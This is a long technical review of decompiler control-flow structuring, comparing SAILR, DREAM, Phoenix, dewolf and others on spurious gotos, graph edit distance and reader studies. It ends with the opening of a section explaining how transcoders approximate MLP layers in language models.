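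The Radeco programmer complained that Yakdan and colleagues never conclusively showed that these measures preserve behaviour. The complaint seems justified, because neither version of the list mentions a global variable that a called function changes without receiving it as an argument. This would happen in `schedule_job` if `EARLY_EXIT` were a stored variable and `next_job` changed it. An implementation may well handle this case anyway.

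The programmer's proposed repair removes the need for such a list. The decompiler performs every test once, at the point where the graph has it, and stores the result in a Boolean variable. The reaching conditions then refer only to these variables. Applied just to the test of the mode, it changes DREAM's version of the function as follows:

```c
if (more && fast) {
    complete_job();
    early = (mode == EARLY_EXIT);
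    if (!early) {
        next_job();
        refresh_jobs();
    }
}
if (!more || !fast)
    refresh_jobs();
if (fast && (!more || !early))
    fast_unlock();
```

Now `fast_unlock` runs exactly when it does in the binary, even if `next_job` changes `EARLY_EXIT`. The last condition never reads `early` before it has a value, because C evaluates `early` only if both flags are set, and in that case the first branch has already run.

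If the decompiler treats every test this way, the output fills up with Booleans, so the programmer also wanted a later pass that puts conditions back in place where this is safe. Using a separate variable for each test also makes conditions harder to simplify. The binary tests `fast` at two points, and the algebra produced the short condition for `fast_unlock` only because it treated both tests as the same *fast*. With separate variables, the simplification fails unless the decompiler first proves that `fast` can't have changed between the tests. That is easy to prove for a function's own copy of a parameter, but often not for a value in memory that other functions can write to. When the decompiler can't prove it, it has to print the longer condition.

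## The case for staying close to the source

Basque and colleagues argue that decompiled code should come as close as possible to the original source, so a decompiler should keep the gotos that programmers wrote and remove only the spurious ones. DREAM, Combing and dewolf all aim to remove gotos from decompiled code, but programmers write them too. Basque and colleagues count 3,754 in version 6.1 of the Linux kernel. A decompiler that removes all of these makes its output differ from the source in places where it could have matched.

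Many gotos in C code jump to cleanup code. A function that takes a lock or reserves memory has to release it however the function ends. C has no built-in way to ensure this, so programmers often put the cleanup code at the end of the function and jump to it from every place where the function may have to stop early. The Linux kernel's coding guide recommends a `goto` for this, and a patch by Carpenter, a developer at Oracle, added that a function with nothing to clean up should just return. The blog post *Use of Goto in Systems Code* finds the labels `out2`, `error0` and `fail2` more than 200 times each. The `goto` in `schedule_job` also jumps to cleanup code, and its label in the original source is `cleanup`.

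Basque and colleagues think researchers aim for goto-free decompiler output because they misapplied Dijkstra's advice, which was meant for people who write programs. A decompiler may print a `goto` because the programmer wrote one or because the decompiler failed to find the structure. Researchers who simply count gotos treat both as failures.

The SAILR paper's argument depends on a stated assumption that the source of a popular, actively maintained program is well written, so decompiled code with the same structure is good code too. This is reasonable for the GNU tools and other common packages tested in the paper, but weaker for badly written programs, where a decompiler that rearranges the code might help the reader more. Enders and colleagues want the decompiler to choose whatever structure is clearest, and they could accept everything the paper says about the causes of spurious gotos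 without giving up that aim.

### What the compiler changed and what the decompiler changed

Basque and colleagues give three reasons why a pattern-matching decompiler prints a `goto`: the programmer wrote it, the decompiler lacks a pattern, or an optimisation gave the control-flow graph a shape that no C construct produces. Phoenix's version of `schedule_job` has three gotos, one for each reason. Decompiler developers can add missing patterns one by one, because a compiler that isn't optimising produces a limited number of shapes. For the shapes that optimisations create, Basque and colleagues propose deoptimisation, which means undoing the compiler's change before structuring the code.

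Other differences from the source come from the decompiler. In `schedule_job`, GCC copied `refresh_jobs`, but DREAM added the repeated conditions, so undoing the compiler's change wouldn't be enough to make DREAM's output match the source. In the source, `refresh_jobs` runs unless both flags are set and the mode is `EARLY_EXIT`. Without a `goto`, DREAM would have to print some form of that condition before `refresh_jobs`.

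Optimisation seems to affect the structure of decompiled code much more than its behaviour. Asjad (2026) makes this distinction when reviewing earlier results in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*. Optimisation clearly damages structure, but Cao and colleagues found no significant drop in how well four decompilers preserved meaning from level O0 to O3. A spurious `goto` is therefore usually a structural fault in code that still behaves correctly.

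### Tracing 3,002 gotos to their causes

To find out which optimisations matter, Basque and colleagues compiled coreutils 9.1 with GCC 9.5 at level O2 and decompiled 1,150 functions with Hex-Rays. They stopped GCC from inlining functions (copying one function's body into another) so that each decompiled function would correspond to one in the source. The output contained 3,002 gotos. Programmers can have written very few of these, since the source of 953 coreutils functions in another of their tests contained only 40.

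GCC compiles a program in passes, each making one kind of change, and can save the program's intermediate form after each pass. When a function had gotos in its decompiled code but none in its source, the researchers ran a binary search through the saved files to find the pass that had introduced the control flow that led to a `goto`. They then switched that pass off, compiled and decompiled the program again, and counted how many gotos had disappeared. If that `goto` was still there, they looked for another pass to switch off. Some passes kept running even with their normal option off, and only undocumented developer options stopped them completely.

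In this way they assigned a cause to every `goto`. The table shows how many were left as they switched off one pass after another. In each row, the passes from the rows above are also off.

| Pass switched off | What the pass does | Gotos left | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 3,002 | |
| jump threading | copies code so that one path can skip a test whose result is already certain | 2,121 | 881 |
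| common subexpression elimination | keeps one copy of a repeated computation and jumps to it | 1,790 | 331 |
| switch conversion | simplifies switches whose cases only assign values | 1,765 | 25 |
| cross jumping | merges identical code from different places | 1,046 | 719 |
| block reordering | copies code to keep frequently used paths together | 708 | 338 |
| loop header changes | moves or copies a loop's test so that it runs less often | 629 | 79 |
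| built-in function inlining | replaces calls such as `strcmp` with instructions | 602 | 27 |

Jump threading and cross jumping account for more than half of the total. Basque and colleagues sort most of the passes into two classes by their effect on the graph. Jump threading, block reordering and the loop header changes copy statements, and switching them off removed 1,298 gotos. Common subexpression elimination, switch conversion and cross jumping merge statements, and switching those off removed 1,075.

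Two other causes produce gotos that these options can't remove. One is switch lowering, in which GCC turns a `switch` into a series of comparisons. No option disables it. The other is functions that never return, such as `exit`. GCC generates no path onward from a call to `exit`, so the next instructions in the binary may belong to an unrelated part of the function. A decompiler that treats `exit` as an ordinary call assumes execution continues into them, and may need a `goto` to express that path. A list of such functions isn't enough to prevent this. The library function `error`, for example, returns only if its first argument is zero, so the decompiler has to check that argument at every call.

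About 17% of the spurious gotos occur even at O0, the level programmers think of as unoptimised. This is possible because O0 disables most, but not all, optimisation passes, according to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*. So a decompiler with special handling only for code compiled above O0 would still print some gotos that are not in the source.

The sizes of the individual drops are less certain than the overall finding. Optimisations often build on one another, so the drop measured for each pass would have been different if the researchers had switched the passes off in a different order. They also chose Hex-Rays because they assumed it matched only basic patterns, but later found that it has more patterns than other decompilers. A simpler decompiler would have produced more gotos, and perhaps a different proportion from each cause.

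### Undoing copied code

Basque and colleagues built SAILR, a structuring method that tries to reverse these changes, as part of a decompiler for angr, an open-source platform for analysing binaries. SAILR divides the graph into regions with one entry and one exit, as DREAM does, and matches patterns inside each region, as Phoenix does. Where no pattern fits, it prints a `goto`. It then searches the code around each `goto` for traces of an optimisation, edits the graph to undo it, and structures the graph again. It repeats this until nothing changes or it reaches a limit.

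The gotos from one round therefore guide the search in the next. Searching only near them saves time, but it assumes that every optimisation worth undoing leaves a `goto` behind. The angr documentation lists three differences from Phoenix: the repeated structuring, the deoptimisations themselves, and a better rule for choosing which edge becomes a `goto` when no pattern fits.

The paper illustrates copied code with a function like this one, where `puts` prints a line of text:

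```c
if (a && b)
    puts("first");
puts("second");
if (b)
    puts("third");
```

As in `schedule_job`, jump threading copies a statement so that one path can skip the second test:

```c
if (a && b) {
    puts("first");
    puts("second");
    goto third;
}
puts("second");
if (b) {
third:
    puts("third");
}
```

To reverse this, SAILR first looks for pairs of statements in the same region that read and write the same places. Two calls to the same function form a pair if their arguments come from the same places, as with the two calls that print "second". Because a compiler may copy several statements at once, SAILR extends each pair through the code that follows until the two copies differ. It then checks that both copies can continue to the same block, here the one that prints "third", and that at least one of them gets there through a `goto`.

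SAILR next merges the two copies, so both paths run through the same code. Before the merge, the path from the first branch always went on to print "third", whereas the other path tested `b` first. SAILR preserves this behavior by adding conditions after the merged code, so the program now prints "third" if `(a && b) || b` is true. This simplifies to `b`, because `b` is true whenever `a && b` is. The resulting code has no `goto` and has the same structure as the source.

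The same steps merge the two calls to `refresh_jobs` in `schedule_job`. SAILR's version of that function matches the source except for names, and its only `goto` is the one the programmer wrote. Like the source, but unlike the binary, it tests `fast` a second time when both flags are set.

Sometimes a second optimisation hides the first. In the coreutils program `fmt`, GCC copied a call that takes the variable `max_width` as an argument. On one of the two paths, `max_width` is always 75, so GCC replaced the variable with the number there, and the two calls no longer match. SAILR detects calls that differ only in this way and checks whether 75 is the only value the variable can have on that path. If it is, SAILR puts the variable back and can then merge the matching calls. It has to undo GCC's changes in reverse order.

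### Undoing merged code

The paper's example of merged code returns the same value in two places. With other names, it looks like this:

```c
if (!ready)
    return -1;
load();
if (!valid)
    return -1;
save();
return 1;
```

Cross jumping keeps only one copy of the repeated code, and the other places jump to it:

```c
    if (!ready)
        goto fail;
    load();
    if (!valid) {
fail:
        result = -1;
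        goto done;
    }
    save();
    result = 1;
done:
    return result;
```

Here SAILR has to copy code. It follows the path from each `goto`'s target until it reaches a block with more than one exit or the end of the function, then puts a copy of everything on that path where the `goto` was. For `goto fail`, the path sets `result` to -1 and returns it, so the copy amounts to `return -1`, as in the source. If the path reaches the end of the function, copying it always removes the `goto`. Otherwise a `goto` may remain, but the new graph may have a shape that another deoptimisation can handle.

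SAILR runs this step after the other deoptimisations that rely on gotos, because it would otherwise copy code that they had just merged. Any `goto`, including one that a programmer wrote, could look like the result of merging, and copying the target every time would bring SAILR close to Combing's approach. For jumps to the end of a function, SAILR therefore copies only up to a fixed amount of code, which Basque and colleagues call arbitrary. The limit is meant to preserve gotos to shared cleanup code, and it is presumably why `goto closing` survives in `schedule_job`. The rule doesn't distinguish a programmer's jumps from the compiler's, so it would replace a programmer's `goto` to a very short ending with a copy and keep the `goto` to a long ending that GCC had merged.

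Lowered switches need their own method, so SAILR looks for a series of tests that compare one variable with different constants and turns them into a `switch`. Basque and colleagues' slides show a `main` function that handles its command-line options with one `switch`. Hex-Rays prints it as nested ifs with three gotos to a shared label. SAILR prints a single `switch`, but with the cases in a different order and the letters replaced by numbers, such as 112 for `p`.

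All these repairs depend on someone having studied the optimisation first. Abusabha and Hwang name this as the method's main limit, because it works only for changes that the decompiler can recognise. *Decoupling is a Necessity* (2026) describes a more recent system that tries to learn the reversal from examples. Its model is trained on pairs of decompiled and source functions, and predicts only the source's sequence of ifs, elses and loops. The training data includes code compiled at optimisation levels O1 to O3 and deliberately obscured code. The system has the same aim as SAILR, but no explicit rule for each optimisation.

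### Measuring closeness to the source

Basque and colleagues use graph edit distance (GED) to measure how closely decompiled code matches the source. Counts of gotos, lines or branches don't measure this. GED is the smallest number of edits that turn one graph into another, where each edit adds or removes a node or an edge. They compute it between the control-flow graphs of the decompiled code and the source, so a score of zero means that the two graphs are the same.

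Computing the exact distance is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for large graphs, and in practice it took too long for graphs with more than about 12 nodes. Basque and colleagues therefore designed an approximation called control-flow graph edit distance, or CFGED. It compares two graphs region by region:

1. Match the nodes of the two graphs. The compiler's debugging information links each source line to machine addresses, and the decompiler records the addresses behind each line it prints.
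2. Find an innermost region that starts at the same node in both graphs, and compute the edit distance between the two versions of it.
3. Add the edits needed to make the edges that leave the region agree.
4. Collapse the region to a single node in both graphs, and repeat until one region is left.

The CFGED is the sum of the edits from all rounds. In the paper's worked example, the first round takes 4 edits and the second takes 3, and the total of 7 equals the exact distance. If a region is too large for an exact calculation, the algorithm estimates its distance.

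Basque and colleagues checked the CFGED approximation on 506 small coreutils functions for which they could compute the exact answer. It was exact for 64% of them and never too low. On large functions it can be far too high. For one graph with more than 200 nodes, it gave 306 when the exact distance was as low as 4.

For `schedule_job`, the measures disagree sharply:

| Measure | Source | SAILR | Phoenix | DREAM |
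|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotos | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| lines | 19 | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| exact GED | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 |
| CFGED | 0 | 0 | 2 | 38 |

DREAM scores best on goto count and Phoenix scores worst, but Phoenix has an almost perfect edit distance from the source and DREAM has a large one. SAILR and Phoenix have the same cyclomatic complexity, although only SAILR's structure matches the source.

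Phoenix scores so well because few of its differences from the source count as edits. After `next_job`, its graph has an edge to `fast_unlock` where the source has one to the shared `refresh_jobs`. Removing one edge and adding the other makes two edits. The extra call to `refresh_jobs` adds no edits because it sits inside a block that exists anyway, and the labels add none because a `goto` is just another edge in a control-flow graph. DREAM's repeated tests add many edits because each one introduces a node and its edges. The measure thus strongly favours methods that, like Phoenix, print the binary's graph as it is.

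Basque and colleagues also associate a low edit distance with code that is easier to understand. Their evidence comes from Decomperson, an earlier study in which people wrote C code by hand to reproduce a given binary. Among 30 participants who worked on one task, the average GED to the source fell as their code compiled to something closer to the binary. This supports using edit distance to measure closeness to the source, but in that comparison they did not test whether code with a lower GED was easier to read.

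### Results on 7,355 functions

The main test used 26 packages, including `bash`, `tar`, `grep` and `openssh`, chosen at random from the 50 most popular in Debian, a Linux distribution. Basque and colleagues compiled them with GCC 9.5 at level O2, without inlining, and removed the debugging information before decompiling. They kept the 7,355 functions that every decompiler and the measuring tools could process.

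| Version | Gotos | Boolean operators | Calls | Mean CFGED | Median CFGED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| source | 1,367 | 6,180 | 53,995 | 0 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 3,980 | 52,558 | 22.64 | 8 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 4,279 | 52,508 | 22.52 | 8 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 4,850 | 53,202 | 25.50 | 7 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 2,685 | 51,167 | 22.64 | 8 |
| DREAM | 0 | 43,661 | 51,204 | 45.99 | 10 |
| Combing (rev.ng) | 0 | 2,003 | 166,798 | 71.29 | 8 |

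SAILR printed fewer than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays and fewer than a third as many as Phoenix, but still almost twice as many as the source contains. If the ideal is to match the source's number, as Basque and colleagues say, then SAILR, with 1,306 too many, is hardly closer than DREAM, with 1,367 too few. DREAM and Combing print no gotos, but they add other code to avoid them. DREAM's output has seven times as many Boolean operators as the source, and Combing's has three times as many calls.

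SAILR's total CFGED, which measures distance from the source, was 0.5% higher than Hex-Rays's. Basque and colleagues reply that SAILR removes many gotos while leaving the distance almost unchanged, so it must be removing them without damaging the structure. This is a fair defence against the charge that SAILR does what DREAM does. But they also claim that deoptimisation brings the code closer to the source, and if it did, the distance should fall.

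SAILR's output was barely closer to the source than Phoenix's, as measured by CFGED. Summed over all 7,355 functions, SAILR's CFGED was 166,468 and Phoenix's was 166,480, a difference of 12 edits. A test on 953 coreutils functions measured the effects of SAILR's two steps separately. Adding the missing patterns to an improved Phoenix reduced the gotos from 1,761 to 1,410 and the total CFGED from 40,733 to 40,384. Deoptimisation then reduced the gotos to 666, but CFGED rose slightly, to 40,489. The paper concludes that both steps are needed to lower both measures, which these numbers support for gotos but not for CFGED.

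There are at least two possible reasons. SAILR sometimes merges code that the compiler never copied, and these mistakes may cancel out the gains. Or the approximation may be too coarse to detect such small improvements, since removing one spurious `goto` may save only two edits. The results for `schedule_job` and `fmt` show that deoptimisation can recover the source's structure exactly, but the Debian totals don't show that it does so often enough to reduce the average distance.

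The evidence against the goto-free methods is stronger, but it concerns a minority of functions. DREAM's mean CFGED is twice that of Hex-Rays and Combing's is more than three times as high, yet the medians of all six methods lie between 7 and 10. Combing, SAILR and Hex-Rays all have a median of 8. The choice of method therefore makes little difference to the CFGED of a typical function, and the means differ because a smaller number of functions have very high scores. Combing also triples the total number of calls, but the median function has three calls both in Combing's output and in the source.

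Those are probably the larger and more tangled functions, where conditions and copies multiply. CFGED is also least reliable on these functions. It gave DREAM's version of `schedule_job` a score of 38 when the exact distance was 21, so some of the gap between the means may come from the approximation. SAILR also does badly on some functions. In the sample results on PyPI's *The SAILR Evaluation Pipeline*, the `main` function of the file-moving program `mv` has no gotos in the source, while SAILR's version has 11 and a CFGED of 309.

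In a smaller test on the kind of code that the argument started from, Basque and colleagues decompiled 802 Linux kernel functions whose source contained 120 gotos in total. SAILR produced 136, Hex-Rays 311, Ghidra 352 and Phoenix 457. This was SAILR's best result on gotos, although a total close to the source's doesn't prove that the gotos are in the same places. Ghidra had the lowest total CFGED at 18,576, compared with 19,096 for SAILR, 25,903 for Combing and 29,400 for DREAM.

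The figures for Phoenix, DREAM and Combing in all these comparisons come from new versions that Basque and colleagues wrote for SAILR, because Phoenix's code wasn't public, DREAM's no longer built, and an early release of rev.ng crashed on most coreutils binaries. Putting all the methods into one decompiler also has an advantage, because differences in the output then come from structuring and not from some other stage. But a competitor implemented the goto-free methods, and DREAM's printed version of `schedule_job` lacks an `else` that its published rules should have produced. Basque and colleagues released the decompiler, the measuring tools and all the decompiled code, so others can check the work. They didn't recompile the output and run it, and they checked that it behaved correctly only by inspecting a small sample by hand.

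## How much source structure a binary still determines, and whether readers need it

A decompiler can recover the source's structure only where the binary still determines it, and doing so is useful only if it helps the people who read the code. The SAILR and dewolf papers disagree about how much of that structure the binary determines and whether recovering it helps readers.

### Two sources, one binary

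Some differences between C programs disappear completely in compilation. Here are two ways to write the same steps:

```c
/* version A */
if (ready() && valid())
    save();

/* version B */
if (ready()) {
    if (valid())
        save();
}
```

In both versions, the processor calls `ready`, jumps to the end if the result is zero, calls `valid`, jumps to the end if that result is zero, and otherwise calls `save`. GCC splits combined conditions into separate branches when it translates C into its internal form, as Basque and colleagues describe. The two versions are identical after that step, so GCC produces the same instructions for both, and no decompiler could tell from the binary which one the programmer wrote.

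The extent of a loop can be just as uncertain:

```c
/* version A */
while (!done())
    work();
report();

/* version B */
while (1) {
    if (done()) {
        report();
        break;
    }
    work();
}
```

These have the same control-flow graph. The block that calls `done` has one edge to `work`, which leads back to it, and another to `report`, which leads onwards. The graph doesn't show whether `report` was inside the loop's body in the source. Here the choice wouldn't affect the edit distance, because the graphs are identical. In other functions such choices can cause large structural differences, and Basque and colleagues call many of them undecidable.

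Gotos can vanish in the same way. The code `if (!ready()) goto end; save(); end:` has the same control-flow graph as `if (ready()) save();`. This may be common. Basque and colleagues compiled 5,752 functions from Debian packages with GCC at O0, which optimises very little. The source contained 1,000 gotos and SAILR's output contained 426, so at least 574 of the programmers' gotos were missing, although SAILR is designed to preserve them. Some of these probably skipped forward, as in the example, and SAILR may have replaced others with copies of the short ending they jumped to.

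This makes the totals at higher optimization levels harder to interpret. SAILR printed 1,148 gotos at O1, close to the source's 1,000, but at least 722 of them were spurious if no more of the programmers' gotos survived at O1 than at O0.

### How far knowledge of one compiler carries

Basque and colleagues also found three causes of the spurious gotos that SAILR leaves. Sometimes angr fails to detect that a function never returns, so it builds the wrong graph. Sometimes SAILR turns the wrong edge into a `goto`, and the deoptimisations then miss the traces they rely on. And sometimes SAILR merges blocks that the compiler never duplicated. The researchers expect that searching over several possible edges and merges would fix the last two problems. But a search wouldn't help where code repeated by the programmer and code duplicated by the compiler produce the same graph.

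In rare cases the problem leaves no `goto`, because two optimisations can combine to produce a graph that happens to fit an ordinary pattern. The decompiler then prints tidy code that differs from the source, and SAILR has no `goto` to search near. Basque and colleagues say this happens because many C sources can produce the same binary.

These ambiguities also make CFGED, an approximate edit distance, harder to interpret. It stays high even for functions where SAILR has reversed every optimisation that causes gotos, partly because of the undecidable choices and partly because the approximation can be far too high for large graphs. A high score can therefore mean that the decompiler missed the structure, that it chose a different one equally consistent with the binary, or that the estimate is too high.

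SAILR's rules come from a study of one compiler version, GCC 9.5. Basque and colleagues tested how well the rules work elsewhere by comparing SAILR with Hex-Rays on code from other GCC versions, from Clang (another open-source compiler) and from MSVC (Microsoft's compiler). The MSVC test used the compression library zlib, and the others used coreutils.

| Compiler | Functions | Gotos: source | Gotos: SAILR | Gotos: Hex-Rays | SAILR's CFGED relative to Hex-Rays's |
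|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 5 | 433 | 20 | 152 | 464 | 0.7% higher |
| GCC 9 | 433 | 20 | 169 | 447 | 1.5% higher |
| GCC 11 | 433 | 20 | 170 | 451 | 0.4% higher |
| Clang 14 | 433 | 20 | 167 | 454 | 0.9% higher |
| MSVC 14.20 | 45 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 4.0% higher |

SAILR printed 33% to 38% as many gotos as Hex-Rays on code compiled with Clang and each of the three GCC versions. The optimisations that cause gotos therefore seem to be much the same in GCC and Clang, and Basque and colleagues found similar ones in LLVM, the framework Clang is built on. SAILR's advantage almost disappeared on code compiled with MSVC. Basque and colleagues suggest that Hex-Rays may have special patterns for Windows code, but 45 functions from one library are too few to establish much either way.

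### Why Behner and colleagues think no method can meet every aim

Even a decompiler that knew everything about the compiler would still have to choose between arrangements. Behner and colleagues argue that every structuring method has to make four decisions, and that each one affects the others:

1. which parts of the graph correspond directly to a C construct;
2. what to do with the parts that don't;
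3. in which order to turn parts into code;
4. how to finish in a reasonable time.

For the second decision they list four devices: gotos, copied code, copied conditions and extra variables. Any one of these would be enough to express any part of a graph that has a single entry, but a decompiler that used only one for everything would produce unreadable code. One of their examples is a loop inside another loop, with an exit from the inner one that leaves both. With different names, it looks like this:

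```c
while (a < 100) {
    outer();
    while (b < 20) {
        inner();
        if (c < 50)
            goto done;
        rest();
    }
}
done:
finish();
```

Ghidra and Phoenix print this `goto`. DREAM and dewolf add a variable, set it before leaving the inner loop, and test it afterwards to decide whether to leave the outer loop too. Binary Ninja, Hex-Rays and SAILR replace the `goto` with a copy of the last call and a `return`. A programmer could easily have written that `goto`, in which case SAILR's version would be further from the source than Ghidra's.

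The decisions interact because a choice that improves one part of a function can make another worse. Behner and colleagues show a `switch` that the compiler divided into a few comparisons and a jump table. dewolf recovered the whole `switch`, but SAILR copied the default case to avoid a `goto`, which left one case outside the `switch`, in a separate `if`.

To be sure of finding the best output, a decompiler would have to try every combination of choices. A function with 100 blocks and two options at each block has 2<sup>100</sup> combinations. At a tenth of a nanosecond each, checking them all would take about 10<sup>15</sup> days. About 70% of the samples in Malpedia, a collection of malware, have at least one function of that size. Behner and colleagues conclude that the four challenges inherently cannot all be solved together and that every method must make trade-offs.

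This argument rules out trying every candidate, but it doesn't prove that no fast method exists. The number of routes through a road network also grows exponentially, and navigation software still finds the shortest one quickly. Behner and colleagues show that many candidates can be ignored. For any entry block, for example, a search need only consider one of the regions that translate directly into C. A more basic difficulty is that even an exhaustive search would need a measure of which output is best, and researchers don't agree on one.

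Time limits matter in practice. Behner and colleagues ran ten decompilers on 1,000 malware functions and allowed five minutes for each. Hex-Rays produced nothing for about 10% of the functions, dewolf and Ghidra for about 26%, SAILR for 31%, DREAM for 40% and rev.ng for 97%. These figures reflect more than structuring. SAILR and DREAM ran in a slow Python implementation, and rev.ng can only decompile whole programs, which probably caused extra failures.

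All three researchers also worked on dewolf, but they no longer recommend avoiding gotos in general. They advise future decompilers to keep all four devices available, and they think Binary Ninja comes closest to this, since it uses every device except extra variables. They still want the output that is easiest to understand, whether or not it resembles the source, because malware source may be badly written or deliberately obscured before compilation, and a decompiler can't identify every optimisation afterwards. They now disagree with Basque and colleagues mainly about whether the source is a good guide to what readers need, and less about gotos.

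### Guessing the likely source

When a binary is consistent with several source programs, knowledge of how programmers usually write can help identify the more likely one. Basque and colleagues expect machine learning to help with the choices they call undecidable, and several recent systems take this approach.

In *PseudoFix*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured how far decompiled code departs from its source in 51 GNU projects. Averaged over optimization levels O0 to O3, Hex-Rays's output had 108% more lines than the source and 48% higher cyclomatic complexity. Ghidra's had 83% more lines and 46% higher complexity. Three reverse engineers then sorted the structural differences in a sample of functions into six types, which include gotos, loops of the wrong kind, reversed conditions, and conditions that the decompiler has split or combined.

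PseudoFix gives a language model the decompiled function together with similar pairs of decompiled and source code, and asks it to rewrite the function. On average, 77.83% of the rewritten code recovered the source's structure. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) infers how the source's loops were nested and uses this to guide a language model. *Decoupling is a Necessity* also guides a language model, using the control flow it predicts.

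*Idioms* (Dramko, Le Goues and Schwartz, 2025) describes this kind of decompilation as statistically filling in details that compilation removed. Its system does this mainly for types and names. If such a system were applied to structure, it could pick the right version of the `ready` and `valid` example more often than chance, but it would be relying on the habits of the programmers in its training data and would have no more evidence about this program than SAILR has. The guesses are probably least reliable for unusual code, which includes a lot of malware.

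A model that rewrites code may change what the code does. PseudoFix checks for this by comparing the program's observable behaviour before and after the rewrite, but it can miss differences on inputs that the check doesn't cover. *DecompileBench* (2025) compares six conventional decompilers with six that use language models on 23,400 functions from 130 programs. The language-model systems scored higher for understandability than the commercial tools, although their functional correctness was 52.2% lower. Another language model judged the understandability, so the result doesn't show that people understood the code better.

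### Studies with readers

Yakdan reports the most detailed test of whether structure helps people, a comparison of the decompilers Hex-Rays, DREAM and DREAM++. The participants were 21 students who had completed a malware course and 9 professional analysts. Three malware analysts outside the project supplied functions from real malware, so that the researchers couldn't favour their own tool. Each participant worked on two functions from each decompiler, without knowing which one had produced the code. They answered questions about what the code did, and a score above 70% counted as a pass.

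| Decompiler | Students: mean score | Students: passes out of 42 | Experts: mean score | Experts: passes out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM++ | 70.2% | 30 | 84.7% | 15 |
| DREAM | 50.8% | 16 | 79.2% | 15 |
| Hex-Rays | 37.9% | 11 | 61.4% | 9 |

DREAM and DREAM++ both produce goto-free code, so DREAM++'s other changes, such as simpler expressions and better names, must explain why students passed almost twice as many tasks with it as with DREAM. Comparing DREAM with Hex-Rays is a better test of the effect of gotos. Students passed only five more tasks with DREAM than with Hex-Rays, and Yakdan didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. Experts did equally well with both DREAM versions and worse with Hex-Rays, as one would expect if gotos were the problem. But none of the differences that Yakdan tested among the experts was statistically significant, and the graders could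 tell which decompiler each answer referred to.

Enders and colleagues ran three online surveys while developing dewolf, with 37, 44 and 54 complete responses. Most participants were students or colleagues, and some were professional reverse engineers.

In the first survey, each participant read one decompiler's version of the Ackermann function, a recursive mathematical function, and worked out what it returned. Participants understood the output of Ghidra, Hex-Rays and an early dewolf that closely followed DREAM++ about equally well. But the source is only three lines of ifs and returns, so there was little structure for a decompiler to get wrong. When participants compared small samples side by side, most disliked deep nesting, but they had no clear preference about gotos.

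In the second survey, more than 60% of participants recognised from dewolf's output that a function generated internet domain names, as malware does to contact its operators. This shows that people can understand the output, but the survey tested no other decompiler, so it doesn't show that the output's structure helped them.

In the third survey, participants ranked three versions of one function, and 83% put dewolf's first. Many praised it for using a `switch` where the others had nested ifs. But the source also contained a `switch`, so in this respect dewolf's version was both the clearest and the closest to the source. The result is therefore consistent with the view that readers need the source's structure and with the view that they only need clear code.

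In the same survey, Enders and colleagues asked whether people would accept code whose structure differs from the assembly's, such as copied code or a section moved into a new function. In some scenarios a majority preferred a version that clearly departed from the assembly. Enders and colleagues take this as support for bolder restructuring, but it doesn't count against SAILR, which also departs from the assembly when it undoes optimisations. They didn't ask whether people would accept departures from the source.

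Rankings are weaker evidence than tests of understanding, because people may prefer code that doesn't help them. In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 students and professionals decompiled code with and without variable names and types predicted by a machine-learning system. Participants preferred the code with predictions but weren't significantly faster or more accurate with it. This result also makes it less certain that better names explain the students' success with DREAM++.

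Several newer evaluations rely on preferences or on automated judges. For ALT4Decompile, 12 people compared four decompiled versions of each function with the source, and ALT4Decompile's received the most votes. In *FidelityGPT* (2025), 15 people with experience in binary analysis rated decompiled code before and after a language model repaired it. In *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026), language models scored decompilers on five aspects of readability. Hex-Rays did best overall, and angr, the platform that includes SAILR, came last on every aspect. The aspects also cover names and types, so the scores don't show whether SAILR's structuring is hard to read.

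Experience seems to matter in most of these studies. Professionals rated ALT4Decompile lower than beginners did, and its developers think experts can already read the output of commercial decompilers. Yakdan similarly suggests that the experts in the malware study were used to Hex-Rays. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026) studied people who reverse-engineered software with the help of language models, and found that experts' performance hardly changed. A structure that helps students may therefore do little for analysts who use decompilers every day.

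None of these studies compared how well readers understood close-to-source and goto-free versions of the same functions. The Decomperson data that Basque and colleagues cite can't show which version is easier to understand either, because the 30 participants were writing code rather than reading it.

The most relevant evidence comes from Java, where `goto` can't explain any effect of structure because the language has no `goto` statement. *Demystifying and Assessing Code Understandability in Java Decompilation* (2024) analyses why decompiled code can be harder to understand than its source. In one example, the programmer wrote a flat series of ifs, and the decompiler Fernflower turned them into one large, deeply nested `if` that was much harder to follow. A version closer to the source would have been easier to read. But dewolf's survey participants also disliked deep nesting, so a decompiler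 that aimed only for clarity would have avoided it too.

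## The case for judging a replacement model by its outputs

Decompiler researchers can compile a program themselves and compare the decompiled code with the original source, but researchers who replace parts of a neural network can usually compare the replacement only with the network itself. The simplest check is to run both on the same text and see how often they give the same answer. The case for relying on such checks is serious, and much of it is based on how researchers build and train the replacement.

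### How a transcoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For each position in the text, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which its layers update in turn. In most layers, attention copies information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream.

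A single neuron in an MLP often activates for several unrelated reasons. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A transcoder's extra width leaves room for each concept to have its own unit.

Let *x* be the list of numbers that enters the MLP at one position, and *y* the list that comes out. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the standard form of a transcoder:

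*a* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*ŷ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *a* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

The first line is the encoder. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, adds a constant, and passes the result through the activation function *f*, which sets most features to zero. ReLU, the simplest choice, sets negative numbers to zero. JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero, and top-*k* keeps only the *k* largest values. The list *a* holds the resulting activations. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has its own list of output weights, which the transcoder multiplies by the feature's activation. It then adds up these lists and a constant list to get *ŷ*, its prediction of *y*.

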